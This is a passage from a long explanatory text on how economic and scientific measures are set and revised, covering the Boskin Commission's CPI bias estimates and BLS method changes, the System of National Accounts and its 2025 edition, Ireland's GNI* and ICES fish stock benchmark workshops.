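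BLS economists also pointed out that the agency already adjusted for quality. They calculated that its treatment of goods that disappeared from the shops lowered measured inflation by 1.76 points a year. Gordon replies that the commission had usually compared the published index with prices from independent sources, such as *Consumer Reports* and the Sears catalogue, so its estimates covered only what remained after the BLS's adjustments. He adds that 1.65 of the 1.76 points came from "linking", in which the BLS replaces a vanished item, say a blue raincoat, with a black one and treats most of the difference in price as a difference in quality without examining either coat. But he concedes that for food, utilities, cars, motor fuel and personal expenses the commission added its own estimate to a series that the BLS had already adjusted. The objection therefore has some force for those categories,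 which contribute about 0.14 of the 0.61 points by the commission's own weights, but little for the others.

Another complaint was that the commission had paid too little attention to goods that get worse. Gordon's later work partly supports this. He compared women's dresses in the Sears catalogue from 1914 to 1988 and found that their quality had declined and that the BLS had understated the rise in clothing prices for decades after the war. He also found that it had understated rents. He now thinks the commission should have estimated the bias in clothing in 1995–96 at zero instead of 1.0 percent a year, and the bias in rents at about minus 0.5 instead of plus 0.25.

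The economists Jerry Hausman and William Nordhaus thought the commission had been too cautious about new products. Mobile phones are the standard example. More than 40 million Americans subscribed to a mobile service by 1996, but the BLS did not add mobile phones to the index until 1998, because it classed telephones under housing and did not regard a mobile phone as a housing cost. Hausman estimated that this omission alone had overstated the rise in telephone prices by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year since 1985.

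Even the commission's supporters agreed that its figure could not hold for all periods. Gordon calculates that if the index had overstated inflation by 1.5 percent a year for centuries, the median income in 1569 would have been $5.60 a year in today's money, enough for only 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. He chose 1569 because the painter Pieter Brueghel the Elder died that year, and the peasants in Brueghel's paintings look well fed. The bias must therefore have been near zero or negative at some point.

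The BLS's most serious objection was that nobody could turn the estimate into a procedure. The agency's staff must produce a number every month by rules they can apply the same way each time, and no such rule gives the value of a wider choice of vegetables. The commission proposed a second index, which the BLS would publish once a year and revise whenever research improved, so that it would never be final. This would have solved part of the problem, but somebody would still have had to judge what the wider choice was worth. The commission's figure was useful evidence that the index was too high and roughly by how much. But two equally competent panels could easily have arrived at 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, and a pensioner who lost money because of the difference would have had a reasonable complaint.

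### The fight over benefits

The commission had expressed the error in dollars, which made it politically difficult to ignore. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, estimated that a bias of 1.1 points would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006 and $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008. The commission's members remarked that the bias would be the fourth largest federal programme, after social security, health care and defence. In *The CPI Commission*, Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1997) also argued that if inflation had been lower than the index showed, average real earnings had risen over the previous quarter of a century rather than fallen.

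The commission also had a historical example of an error with lasting effects. Until the 1980s the BLS measured homeowners' costs partly by house prices and mortgage rates, which rose very fast in the 1970s. It then switched to estimating what owners would pay to rent their homes. The new method reached the CPI-W, the index used for social security, in 1985. But the BLS never revises its published index, because contracts and laws have already relied on it, so pensions that had risen too much stayed too high. Treasury economists estimated that the error had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, including interest. The commission wrote that nobody would suggest taking the money back.

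It asked Congress and the President to decide whether they wanted to go on overcompensating people. If not, they could pass a law subtracting some amount from the index before applying it to benefits and tax brackets, an idea known as "CPI minus X". Some members of both houses were interested at first, but the American Association of Retired Persons, the main lobby for older Americans, lobbied them against it.

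Gordon thinks the disappearance of the budget deficit was probably more decisive. The deficit was $281 billion in 1992. By the third quarter of 1997, less than a year after the report, it was running at an annual rate of $0.3 billion, and it then became a surplus, which removed the main reason to take on the pensioners. This suggests that much of the commission's support in Congress came from people who wanted to save money, although that does not make its estimate wrong. The same senators would probably have been less interested in a panel that found the index too low.

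### What the BLS changed

The BLS had known about many of the problems before the commission existed. Greenlees traces the outside concern to a paper that BLS economist Marshall Reinsdorf presented in 1990. Reinsdorf found that the official indices for many foods and fuels rose faster than the average of the prices that went into them. He first attributed the gap to discount shops, but later showed that most of it came from formula bias. His colleague Brent Moulton explained the mechanism in 1993 and suggested using geometric means to fix it.

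In January 1995, five months before the Senate appointed the commission, the BLS began to remove the bias from food and housing. For food it used "seasoning", which means waiting some months after collecting the price that sets an item's weight before using the item's prices in the index. In 1996 it extended the method to the rest of the index. Together, the two steps lowered measured inflation by about 0.24 percentage points a year. By mid-1995 the agency had not decided to use geometric means, but its staff had written a plan for the necessary computer changes.

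Seasoning corrected what the BLS itself considered an error, since the agency had always meant to price a fixed basket. Allowing for shoppers who switch from one kind of apple to another changed what the index measured. The BLS treated the two separately, which was probably the most important decision it made in the process. Its research showed that an index free of formula bias still rose faster than one built from geometric means. The remaining gap was due to substitution, so the agency would have to defend geometric means as a way to account for it.

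In April 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing a monthly experimental index that used geometric means throughout, with figures going back to December 1990. Its staff reviewed the evidence on how people respond to price changes, and it hired outside experts to advise on whether geometric means described that response fairly. In April 1998 it announced that it would adopt them for the official index, starting with the figures for January 1999. It exempted 15 of its 211 categories, such as rent, electricity and doctors' services, because it did not expect consumers to respond quickly or smoothly to price changes in them. Because people spend so much on housing, the change covered only about 61 percent of spending.

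The BLS expected the change to slow the index by 0.2 points a year, less than a fifth of the commission's figure. Congress had declined to subtract anything from the index, but the improved formula automatically reduced pension increases. After twenty years, a pension that rises 0.2 points a year more slowly is about 4 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The BLS avoided a political crisis largely because it had published a trial version for a year, then announced the method months ahead, and could give a reason for the change that had nothing to do with the budget.

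Some of the commission's advice pushed the index up. When carmakers added equipment to meet pollution rules, the BLS had treated it as an improvement in the car, so its cost did not count as inflation. The commission thought such rules worked like a tax, and in 1999 the BLS began to count the cost as a price increase.

The agency also adopted the hedonic method, which Griliches had applied to cars for Stigler's committee. This method estimates statistically how much buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as a computer's memory, which lets the agency separate improvements in quality from increases in price. The BLS began using it for computers in 1998 and televisions in 1999. The effect on the whole index was small. Computers made up only 0.234 percent of it in 1998, and hedonic estimates need more data than the BLS usually collects.

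The BLS turned down other suggestions, including one to collect prices for many goods nationally instead of city by city. The commission reasoned that a television costs much the same everywhere, but BLS researchers tested whether prices followed a common national trend and found that in most categories they did not.

Only the separate chained CPI, which uses a superlative formula, allows for switching between categories, such as from beef to chicken. The BLS has to revise that index as spending data come in, and pensions cannot easily be revised to match, so the agency left the formula of the older indices alone. In 2002 it began updating the older indices' spending weights every two years instead of about every ten. Greenlees admits that the BLS had been reasonably comfortable with the old schedule, and that its simulations found little effect from more frequent updates. Outside criticism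 made the old schedule hard to defend and made it easier to get funding to change it.

### How much bias is left

In 1999 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), how much of the 1.1-point bias remained. GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000) reports estimates from four former members of the commission; Griliches had died in November 1999. After seven changes to the index's methods, their estimates ranged from 0.73 points (Gordon) to 0.9 (Dale Jorgenson), with Boskin and Ellen Dulberger in between. All four thought that geometric means had removed 0.2 points and that new products and quality were still the largest problem.

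They reached these figures in different ways. Jorgenson counted only the 0.2, because he would not guess at changes whose effect the BLS had not estimated. Boskin and Gordon, who had both signed the original report three years earlier, disagreed about whether its estimate of 1.1 already allowed for improvements that the BLS had announced in advance. Boskin said that it did, and Gordon said that it did not. Abraham told the auditors that nobody could yet produce a reliable estimate of the bias, and this disagreement gives some support to her view.

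The chained index provided firmer evidence on upper-level substitution bias, which the commission had put at only 0.15 points a year. From January 2000 to January 2006, the chained index rose 0.38 points a year more slowly than the main index. In his 2006 retrospective, Gordon concludes that the commission's estimate should have been 0.45 to 0.50 for the mid-1990s, when the spending weights were much older. He lowers the figure for quality and new products from 0.6 to about 0.4 because of his findings on clothing and rent. His revised total for 1995–96 is 1.2 or 1.3, higher than the commission's.

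That may be too high. The gap between the two indices was nearly 0.8 points in 2000, when energy prices moved sharply, and about 0.3 in each of the next four years. BLS simulations for the 1990s also gave about 0.3. Using 0.3 in Gordon's sum brings the total back to about 1.1. The commission's overall figure may have been nearly right because errors in its parts cancelled out.

Gordon estimated that a bias of 0.8 points remained in 2006, with 0.4 from substitution, 0.1 from outlets and 0.3 from quality and new products. He thought that fully allowing for inventions and longer lives would raise it to at least 1.0. Moulton, who helped find the formula bias, put the figure at about 0.85 in a 2018 paper for the Brookings Institution. So estimates have stayed near 0.8 for about two decades. In 1997 Boskin and colleagues expected statistical agencies to remove 0.4 to 0.5 points within a year or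 so and another 0.2 to 0.3 over several years, which would have left 0.3 to 0.5.

The BLS was right not to subtract the rest, because the amount depends heavily on how one values better surgery or a new kind of phone. The commission got the BLS to explain its methods and adopt improvements that the bureau's own economists had been working on, with more money and probably sooner than it would have otherwise. The commission could not make its own estimate part of the index, and it stopped work once it had reported.

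The members had foreseen the last problem and asked Congress to establish a permanent committee of independent experts, with rotating membership, to review the index every three years or so. The nearest equivalent was an advisory committee of academics that began work in 2000, but it lacked the independent organiser that the commission had wanted. The next major outside review, by Charles Schultze's panel, took place because the BLS helped to arrange and pay for it.

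## International standards and the national accounts

National accountants have something close to the regular review that the Boskin Commission wanted for the price index. Five international organisations maintain their common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). In recent decades they have revised it about every fifteen years, with help from an expert group and comments from statistical offices around the world. The UN Statistical Commission, whose members are 24 governments at a time, decides whether to adopt each new edition. The SNA has no legal force, but nearly every country follows it, at least roughly.

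### What the manual fixes and what it leaves open

The SNA defines what counts as production, which Kuznets and the Commerce Department disagreed about in the 1940s. It also defines which people and companies belong to an economy, and sorts them into sectors such as households, government and financial companies. A company belongs to the economy of the country where it is resident, even if all its owners live abroad.

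Accounting identities tie these definitions together. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $100, the miller sells flour to a baker for $150, and the baker sells bread to households for $250. Leaving taxes aside, an accountant can calculate GDP in three ways:

- production = each business's sales minus the inputs it bought = 100 + 50 + 100 = 250
- expenditure = consumption + investment + exports − imports = 250
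- income = wages + profits in all three businesses = 250

The three totals must agree, because whatever a business does not pay to its suppliers goes to its workers or its owners. Statistical offices estimate the totals partly from different sources, such as business surveys, household surveys and tax returns, so a gap between them exposes errors. The United States publishes the gap every quarter as a "statistical discrepancy". Like Regnault's test of whether thermometers agree with each other, this check cannot show that the measure is the right one. The totals would agree just as well if accountants counted unpaid housework in all three.

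The manual leaves much of the practical work to each country. National statisticians choose their own surveys, decide how to estimate undeclared work, judge how fast machines wear out, and choose how much detail to publish. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023) explains in its recommendations for the newest edition that the manual avoids calling anything mandatory because compliance cannot be enforced. The manual uses "standard" for the tables every country is meant to produce and "supplementary" for those that only some can manage.

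The International Labour Organization, the IMF and other organisations also publish a manual for consumer price indices, issued in 2004 and updated in 2020. It too leaves a lot open, including whether a country should use a cost-of-living index or measure the price of a fixed list of goods. But it warns statisticians against the averaging method that produced 12.5 percent inflation from apples whose prices had not changed. Britain's Retail Prices Index still uses that method for some goods. In 2020 the British government refused to allow a change before 2030, because the holders of inflation-linked government bonds would have lost money.

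### From Stone's report to a single world system

In December 1945 a League of Nations subcommittee met to consider how to make countries' national income figures comparable. The British economist Richard Stone, who had helped build Britain's wartime accounts, wrote the main part of its report. The United Nations published it in Geneva as Stone (1947), *Measurement of national income and the construction of social accounts*. Stone proposed a set of linked accounts in place of a single total, so that each payment would appear as one party's spending and another's receipt. This made errors easier to find and showed how money moved between households, companies and government.

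The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, soon created a demand for such figures, and Stone led the work on common methods for the countries that received it. He then chaired the group that wrote the first SNA, which the UN published in 1953. It had six accounts and ran to fewer than 50 pages, and each later edition has been longer than the one before. The 1968 edition, on which Stone also worked, added tables showing what each industry buys from the others. The next revision took ten years (UN Statistical Commission, 1993). It introduced a full set of accounts for each sector, including balance sheets (van de Ven, 2022), and classified spending on computer software and mineral exploration as investment.

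For much of this time communist countries used a different standard, the material product system. Rangelova, in a study of central and eastern Europe, traces it to Soviet planners and statisticians in the early 1920s. After the Second World War it spread to the countries under Soviet influence, and 16 countries used it at some point. It counted goods and the services that helped make or distribute them, such as freight transport and retail trade. It left out most other services, including health care, education and public administration, because Marxist economists thought only work on material goods created new value. If the households in the example also paid a doctor $50, GDP would be $300 but material product would still be $250.

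The material product system had equal status with the SNA in UN statistics from the early 1970s. UN statisticians tried to connect the two, and by 1987 the UN Statistical Commission was urging further trial calculations of GDP for some centrally planned economies and of material product for some market economies. These calculations would have allowed comparison without either side giving up its definitions, but the collapse of communist governments ended the need for them. *Transformation from MPS to SNA* describes how China converted its old figures for 1952 to 1978 into GDP by adding the missing services and adjusting other data.

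The SNA became the only world standard mainly because the governments using the material product system fell or changed their economic policies, so its universal use is weak evidence that its definitions are the best ones. Nobody had shown that the Soviet definition of production was false. Countries also had practical reasons to switch. *Economies in Transition*, a 1991 paper, says the SNA's main advantages were that it brought other economic statistics into one framework and was comparable with the figures of Western countries and international agencies. The material product system also had no measures of disposable income, saving or public debt, according to the encyclopaedia article *Material Product System*, and a finance minister in a market economy needs all of these.

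### How counting research as investment raised American GDP

Suppose the baker in the example spends $150 on flour and $80 on wages and keeps $20 as profit. Of the wages, $30 goes to an employee who is developing a loaf that stays fresh for two weeks. Until 2008 the SNA treated that $30 as an ordinary cost of making bread, and GDP was $250. The 2008 edition treats research as something the baker produces and keeps, like an oven his staff had built. His output is now $280, made up of $250 of household consumption and $30 of investment. Wages remain $80 and his profit rises from $20 to $50. GDP therefore rises to $280, although the baker makes and sells the same amount of bread.

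The case for counting research as investment is that a successful recipe brings in money for years, like an oven, which already counts. The main difficulty is valuation. Companies rarely sell their research, so accountants usually value it at what it cost, which means a failed project adds as much to GDP as a successful one with the same budget. The change was considered for the System of National Accounts 1993 but rejected, partly because of doubts that statisticians could measure research well.

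The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American accounts, tested the idea in a separate satellite account before changing GDP. In July 2013 it adopted the new treatment, along with a similar one for films, books and other artistic works. Together with other changes and new data, this raised GDP for 2012 by about $560 billion, or 3.6 percent. Research and development accounted for roughly $400 billion of that. The bureau recalculated its figures back to 1929 so that the economy would not appear to have jumped in the year of the change. The revisions raised estimated average growth since 1929 only from 3.2 to 3.3 percent a year.

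The new convention therefore made little difference to measured growth, but it mattered more for rules and comparisons that use the level of GDP. American government debt fell as a share of GDP, although the amount owed did not change. When European countries made the same change in 2014, the EU's deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP became slightly looser without a vote.

### How the 2025 edition came about

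The five organisations responsible for the SNA are the UN Statistics Division, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They work together through the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts. An expert group, which the working group proposed in the early 2000s, advises it on changes to the SNA.

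The initial list of issues, identified in July 2020, drew partly on the existing research agenda. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Towards the 2025 SNA* lists the ten task teams that researched the issues, on subjects such as digitalisation, globalisation and Islamic finance. The teams set out their recommendations in 65 guidance notes. Countries made trial estimates for some of the proposed changes before anyone decided whether to adopt them, which was new to the process. The BLS had done much the same when it published an experimental price index before changing the official one.

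The working group then held global consultations on the notes, a combined list of recommendations, the new and heavily revised chapters, and finally the whole draft. The last ran from 17 June to 13 September 2024, according to the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Consultations*. The proposals were public, but few people commented on some of the technical parts. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* on the digitalisation chapter counts 32 comments from 13 respondents. One respondent pointed out that the section on AI did not mention AI services, and the drafters proposed adding a few words to a paragraph about cloud computing.

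In early 2024, a year before it voted on the finished text, the Statistical Commission accepted all but one of the recommendations. The working group and its experts had wanted to count "marketing assets", such as brands, as something that companies produce. SNA News' *UNSC Endorses Proposed Changes to SNA* (2024) reports that the Commission rejected this on conceptual and practical grounds and sent it back for more research. So governments sometimes overrule the experts, in this case on one of the few changes that UN Statistical Commission background papers had said might affect GDP significantly.

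The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new edition in March 2025. In June the UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended only that countries "consider" it as the international standard. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, set a target of 2029–30 for countries to start using it. Some countries had not yet moved to the 2008 edition. The Commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025) records that several governments worried about the cost.

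The text was still open to correction after its adoption. In January 2026 the lead editor told the working group that, after discussions with Eurostat, the treatment of one kind of depletion (the running down of natural resources) needed to change. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Meeting of the ISWGNA* (2026) shows that members agreed to inform the expert group of the correction, which would alter some of the main tables. The Commission has also asked for a review of both groups' mandates, led by member states, by 2027, to keep the process "inclusive and transparent". The procedure for changing the standard is public, but a small number of specialists do most of the work, and some governments evidently want more control over them.

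### What the 2025 edition changed

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. It makes twelve changes to concepts, four of which affect GDP or net domestic product (GDP minus the wearing out of buildings, machines and other assets).

One of the four is to treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost. Under the old rules, a country that pumped and sold its last oil counted the sales in both gross and net product, and neither figure showed that the oil was gone. Under the new rules, statisticians will subtract the value of the lost oil from net domestic product. They will also subtract the depletion of biological resources, which should in principle include overfished stocks. Depletion is hard to estimate. For its experimental figures, the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates it by the net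 profits of the extractive industries. The new edition also makes growth in net domestic product the preferred measure of growth in principle, though countries will go on publishing GDP beside it.

The edition also counts data as an asset that companies and governments produce. Under the new rules, a supermarket is investing when it records what its customers buy and uses the records for years to plan its stock. Few companies sell such records, so accountants will again value them by adding up the costs, including those of planning the collection and getting access to the information. This method has the same weakness as it does for research, because records that barely help a company count for as much as records that double its sales if they cost the same to collect. The British government report *Data investment in the UK, 2024* explains that existing national accounts leave out raw data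 but include databases and software. Statisticians will therefore also have to avoid counting some costs twice.

The national accounts put AI systems in the same class of asset as computer software. A company that develops an AI model and uses it for several years is making an investment, and the development cost adds to GDP. If the company buys data to use only once, to build that model, the data may become part of the model's value, according to the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new edition of the System of National Accounts. A company that pays for short-term access to someone else's model is normally buying a service, which counts as an input used up in production. The classification probably changes GDP very little, since statisticians could already count AI programs as software. It also doesn't measure how capable a model is, so two models that cost the same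 to develop would enter the accounts at the same value.

### How the EU made a voluntary manual binding

The European Communities had their own version of the SNA from around 1970, the European System of Accounts, but for a long time it was not law. This became awkward in 1988, when member countries began to contribute the same percentage of their gross national income (GNI) to the EU's budget. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. These contributions were a small part of the budget at first and later became the largest. A government that understated its national income would pay less, and the others would have to make up the difference.

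In 1996 the EU adopted a new version of the European System of Accounts as a regulation, which applies directly as law in every member country. The current version dates from 2013 and follows the UN's 2008 System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN can only recommend the SNA, but the EU version is compulsory in all 27 member countries and removes many of the choices the SNA allows.

Eurostat checks the income figures in some detail. Each country sends it an inventory, a long description of the sources and methods behind its GNI, and Eurostat's staff examine it and visit the statistical office. If they find a weakness, they can enter a "reservation", which keeps the figures for those years open to correction after the normal four-year limit. (Eurostat had much weaker powers over deficit figures until Greece's misreporting came to light.)

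This led the European Commission to ask Britain for another €2.1 billion in October 2014, after Britain revised its national income for the years since 2002, partly to deal with reservations. The prime minister, David Cameron, publicly refused to pay by the December deadline. Britain paid in 2015, in two instalments, after its usual rebate roughly halved the amount. In 2014 its statisticians had also begun to include illegal drugs and prostitution, because the SNA counts any transaction to which both sides agree. That rule was written well before anyone knew what it would cost Britain, and the argument was about when to pay and how much rebate applied.

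When the national accounts began counting research as investment, GNI rose in every country, and so did the maximum that the EU could collect, which was set at 1.23 percent of GNI. The Commission lowered the limit to 1.20 percent so that the accounting change would not enlarge the budget. The EU did not make an equivalent adjustment to the 3 percent limit on deficits.

### Ireland's 26 percent

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that the economy had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, revising its earlier estimate of 7.8 percent. The American economist Paul Krugman called the new figure "leprechaun economics". Employment had risen by less than 3 percent, and few people in Ireland believed that the country had become that much richer in a year.

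The office had followed the rules. A few multinational companies had moved valuable intellectual property, such as patents and software, into Irish subsidiaries. Under the SNA and its European version, intellectual property is an asset, and the income from it belongs to the economy where its owner is resident. If an Irish subsidiary owns a phone's design and pays a factory in China to make it, the phones are the subsidiary's output, and most of the profit from selling them counts as Irish production, even if the phones never pass through Ireland. Aircraft leasing companies, many of them based in Ireland, added to the jump. Later revisions changed the growth figure only slightly.

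GNI, the usual remedy, leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, but it worked badly here. Suppose a foreign-owned subsidiary earns $100 in Ireland from its patents and writes off $60 as the patents lose value, leaving $40 of profit for its foreign owners. GDP includes the whole $100. GNI subtracts the $40 but keeps the $60, because "gross" means before depreciation, even though no Irish resident has gained anything from either sum.

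The statistics office set up a group of economists and users of the figures under Philip Lane, the governor of Ireland's central bank, to recommend a better measure. The group proposed modified gross national income (GNI*), which the office first published in 2017. It is GNI minus the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, and minus the retained profits of companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland but did little other business there. In the example, GNI* comes to zero. For 2016, GNI* was about €190 billion and GDP about €275 billion. Public debt that year looked comfortable at around 73 percent of GDP, but it was around 106 percent of GNI*.

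Standards helped in some ways to make the Irish figure trustworthy. Eurostat could check the calculation against a written rule, and it accepted the result. If the Irish statistics office had smoothed the figure to make it look sensible, critics could reasonably have asked what else it had adjusted. The office kept some details secret because publishing them would have revealed the affairs of individual companies, so outsiders could study the method but not repeat the calculation.

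The problem lay in the rules, which assume that an asset's owner is in the country where people use the asset to produce things. That is usually true of physical assets such as ovens but often not of patents. A multinational can move a patent between countries by signing a contract, usually to reduce its taxes, and a statistical office that follows the standard will record the patent's arrival as growth. Ireland was an extreme case because the companies were so large relative to its economy, but the same transfers must have lowered measured output elsewhere or moved it from places where nobody had been counting it.

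The 2025 edition deals with part of this. It gives more guidance on which member of a multinational group really owns an asset, and it recommends showing foreign-controlled companies separately. Its greater emphasis on net measures would also help. Net domestic product removes the $60 of depreciation in the example, though it still includes the $40 of foreign profit.

Ireland now uses GNI* and other adjusted figures to judge its own economy, but EU law has not adopted them. Ireland's contribution to the EU budget still depends on ordinary GNI, which includes the $60, and its official debt ratio still uses GDP.

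## Benchmark workshops and fish stock assessments

New editions of the national accounts standard can be fifteen years apart, but fishery scientists give advice on many large stocks every year. When they overestimate a stock, fleets may catch far too much of it, as they did with Canada's northern cod in the 1980s. The scientists therefore revise their methods one stock at a time, at scheduled meetings called benchmark workshops, where outside experts re-examine the data and the model. (These workshops are unrelated to AI benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks.) Between workshops, the scientists mostly keep the agreed method and add new data.

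### How scientists estimate a stock

A stock assessment needs data on catch, abundance and biology, according to *Stock Assessment Basics*, an introduction from the US government's fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries. Catch records come mainly from fishing boats and ports. To estimate abundance, research ships trawl or use sound to detect fish. They do this in much the same way each year, so a change in what they find should reflect a change in the stock. Biologists measure samples of fish and estimate their ages, often by counting rings in the ear bones.

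A model then follows each year class, meaning all the fish born in one year, as it shrinks. Fish die from fishing at a rate *F*, called fishing mortality, and from everything else, such as predators and disease, at a rate *M*, called natural mortality. If *N* fish of a year class are alive at the start of a year:

- survivors = *N* × e^−(*F* + *M*)
- catch = (*N* − survivors) × *F* / (*F* + *M*)

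These equations are at the core of SAM, a model that *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment* (Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues, 2023) applies to two Norwegian cod stocks. If there are 1,000 fish, *M* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.4, then 549 fish survive and 451 die, and the fleet's catch accounts for two-thirds of the deaths, or 301.

Scientists have to do this calculation backwards. They know the fleet caught 301 fish and need to find *N* and *F*. The catch alone is not enough, because a fleet would also catch 301 from a year class of 2,000 if it fished less hard, at an *F* of about 0.18. A research ship's survey catches only a tiny share of the fish, but if that share stays the same, its count of this year class will fall by 45 percent over the year in the first case and by 32 percent in the second. The model looks for the values that best fit the catches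 and surveys for all ages and years together.

Natural mortality is harder to estimate, since nobody sees most of those deaths. Scientists usually assume a value, and the assumption can greatly change the estimated number of fish. If *M* is really 0.4 in the example, the same 45 percent fall in the survey means that *F* is only 0.2, and the same catch of 301 implies 2,000 fish instead of 1,000. For Northeast Arctic cod, scientists use cod stomach contents to estimate how many young cod older cod eat, which gives them some evidence about *M*.

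Scientists multiply the model's estimate of the number of fish at each age by the average weight at that age and the share that are mature. The sum across ages is the spawning stock biomass, though some assessments count only females. For the many stocks without good age data, scientists can use simpler models that treat the stock as a single mass of fish and need only total catches and an index of abundance. NOAA Fisheries' *Stock Assessment Model Descriptions* warns that such models work best when the records include periods of both high and low abundance. If a stock has been low throughout its recorded history, the model has little information about how large it could become.

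### From an estimate to a catch limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body based in Copenhagen, advises governments and the EU on catches in the north-east Atlantic. It compares its estimates with reference points, which are levels of biomass and fishing that it has worked out in advance:

- B<sub>lim</sub> is the spawning biomass below which the stock probably produces fewer young.
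- B<sub>pa</sub> is a higher level that leaves a margin for errors in the assessment.
- F<sub>MSY</sub> is the fishing mortality that should give the largest average catch over the long run, known as the maximum sustainable yield (MSY).
- MSY B<sub>trigger</sub> is near the bottom of the range in which spawning biomass should vary when fleets fish at F<sub>MSY</sub>.

ICES normally advises a catch that corresponds to F<sub>MSY</sub>. If spawning biomass is below the trigger, ICES reduces the advised fishing mortality in proportion. Some critics think this is too lenient. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* points out that ICES caps its advice using long-term simulations meant to keep the risk of falling below B<sub>lim</sub> under 5 percent, but the risk in the next year or so can be considerably higher.

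Reference points also come from a model. If scientists decide that natural mortality is higher than they had thought, they have to recalculate the reference points as well as the biomass, and a stock's official status can change even though the fish population has not. According to ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), MSY reference points are valid for up to five to ten years and need regular review. The equivalent US guidance is *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025).

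### Retrospective patterns and Mohn's rho

The estimate for the latest year matters most for the catch limit, but it is also the least certain. Scientists have watched older year classes shrink over many surveys, but they may have seen the youngest fish only once. They revise the estimate as new data come in, which is harmless if the revisions go up as often as down. If the revisions keep going in the same direction, the assessment has a retrospective pattern. This usually means that something the model treats as constant has been changing, such as natural mortality or the share of fish that the survey catches.

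To look for a pattern, analysts run today's model again without the latest year of data, then without the latest two years, and so on. ICES working groups typically do this five times, and a US government laboratory in New England does it seven times. Each run gives the final-year estimate that the model would have produced at the time. Mohn's rho is the average gap between those estimates and the current ones:

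- rho = average of (estimate at the time − current estimate for the same year) / current estimate

Suppose the five runs gave 120, 130, 110, 125 and 115 thousand tonnes for their final years, and the full data now give 100 for each of those years. The estimates were too high by 20, 30, 10, 25 and 15 percent, so rho is 0.20.

Suppose the latest estimate of the spawning stock is 120 thousand tonnes, and the rule allows the fleet to catch 20 percent of it. The limit is 24 thousand tonnes. If the pattern continues, later data will put this year's stock at 120 / 1.20 = 100 thousand tonnes, and the limit should have been 20 thousand. The error grows if the rule also reduces the permitted share when the stock is below a trigger. With a trigger at 110 thousand tonnes, the estimate of 120 thousand leaves the share at 20 percent, but a stock of 100 thousand reduces it to 20 × 100/110, or 18.2 percent.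 The limit should then have been about 18 thousand tonnes, and the fleet was allowed to take about a third more than that. A real forecast works with fishing mortality at each age, but it magnifies errors in much the same way.

A common rule of thumb, based on simulations, is to investigate when rho for spawning biomass is below −0.15 or above 0.20 in fairly long-lived species. The example is right on the limit. Breivik and colleagues object that the acceptable range should depend on the stock, since rho varies by chance and varies more when data are poor. Their test uses the model as it stood five years earlier to simulate the next five years 1,000 times, and calculates rho for each simulation. If the real rho is outside the range containing 95 percent of the simulated values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

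They also changed the simulated world in eight ways, for example by tripling natural mortality or letting fleets report only a third of their catch, to see whether rho would reflect each change. They conclude that rho is useful for finding errors that push estimates in one direction, but not for finding wrong assumptions about how noisy the data are. A small rho is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show that the estimate is right, because in simulations rho has not been related to the size or direction of the true error in the latest year's biomass estimate.

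### A benchmark workshop, step by step

The expert groups that run the assessments propose stocks for a benchmark workshop. An oversight group ranks the proposals by criteria that include how well prepared the scientists are, how risky the present assessment seems and how long ago the last workshop was. ICES's Advisory Committee then decides. Under ICES's published guidelines, a full benchmark re-examines the data, the model and the assumptions behind them, and generally takes more than a year from proposal to approval.

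Smaller changes can go through quicker procedures. An expert group can make minor technical corrections itself, but correcting an entire data series or changing the assumption about natural mortality requires a review by people from outside the group, which generally takes a year. Neither a fishing industry nor an environmental group that dislikes this year's advice can therefore easily get the natural mortality figure changed before the next advice is issued.

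Baltic Sea salmon are going through the full process now. ICES's *How we work* lists a scoping stage in November 2025, a data meeting in May 2026 and the benchmark workshop from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the report due in 2027.

At the data stage, scientists have to justify the boundaries between stocks and supply a map. They also decide which catch records and surveys to trust. Fishers and other outsiders can contribute. ICES's *Benchmark Invitation* (2022), a letter to stakeholder councils, asks people with new data to contact the chair. The chair judges whether the data series is relevant, for instance long enough, and passes it to the scientists.

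The second meeting settles the model. An ICES scientist and one of the external reviewers chair it, and the group spends much of its time testing alternative assumptions. At ICES's *Benchmark workshop for selected plaice stocks (WKBPLAICE)*, for example, the group had to decide how many of the plaice that fishers throw back survive. It tried low, medium and high survival, found that the choice affected estimated spawning biomass more than fishing mortality, and chose the medium figure after a discussion. A different committee might have chosen another figure, but anyone can see what the alternatives were, and the choice will stand until somebody reopens it.

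The workshop also tries to remove retrospective patterns. At the latest benchmark for Northeast Arctic cod, scientists did so by limiting how much the model could vary fishing mortality from year to year. ICES's *Benchmark workshop on horse mackerel and boarfish (WKBHMB)* did something similar for horse mackerel, although its members thought the data probably caused the pattern. They also ran out of time to set up the short-term forecast and left it to the working group that gives the annual advice.

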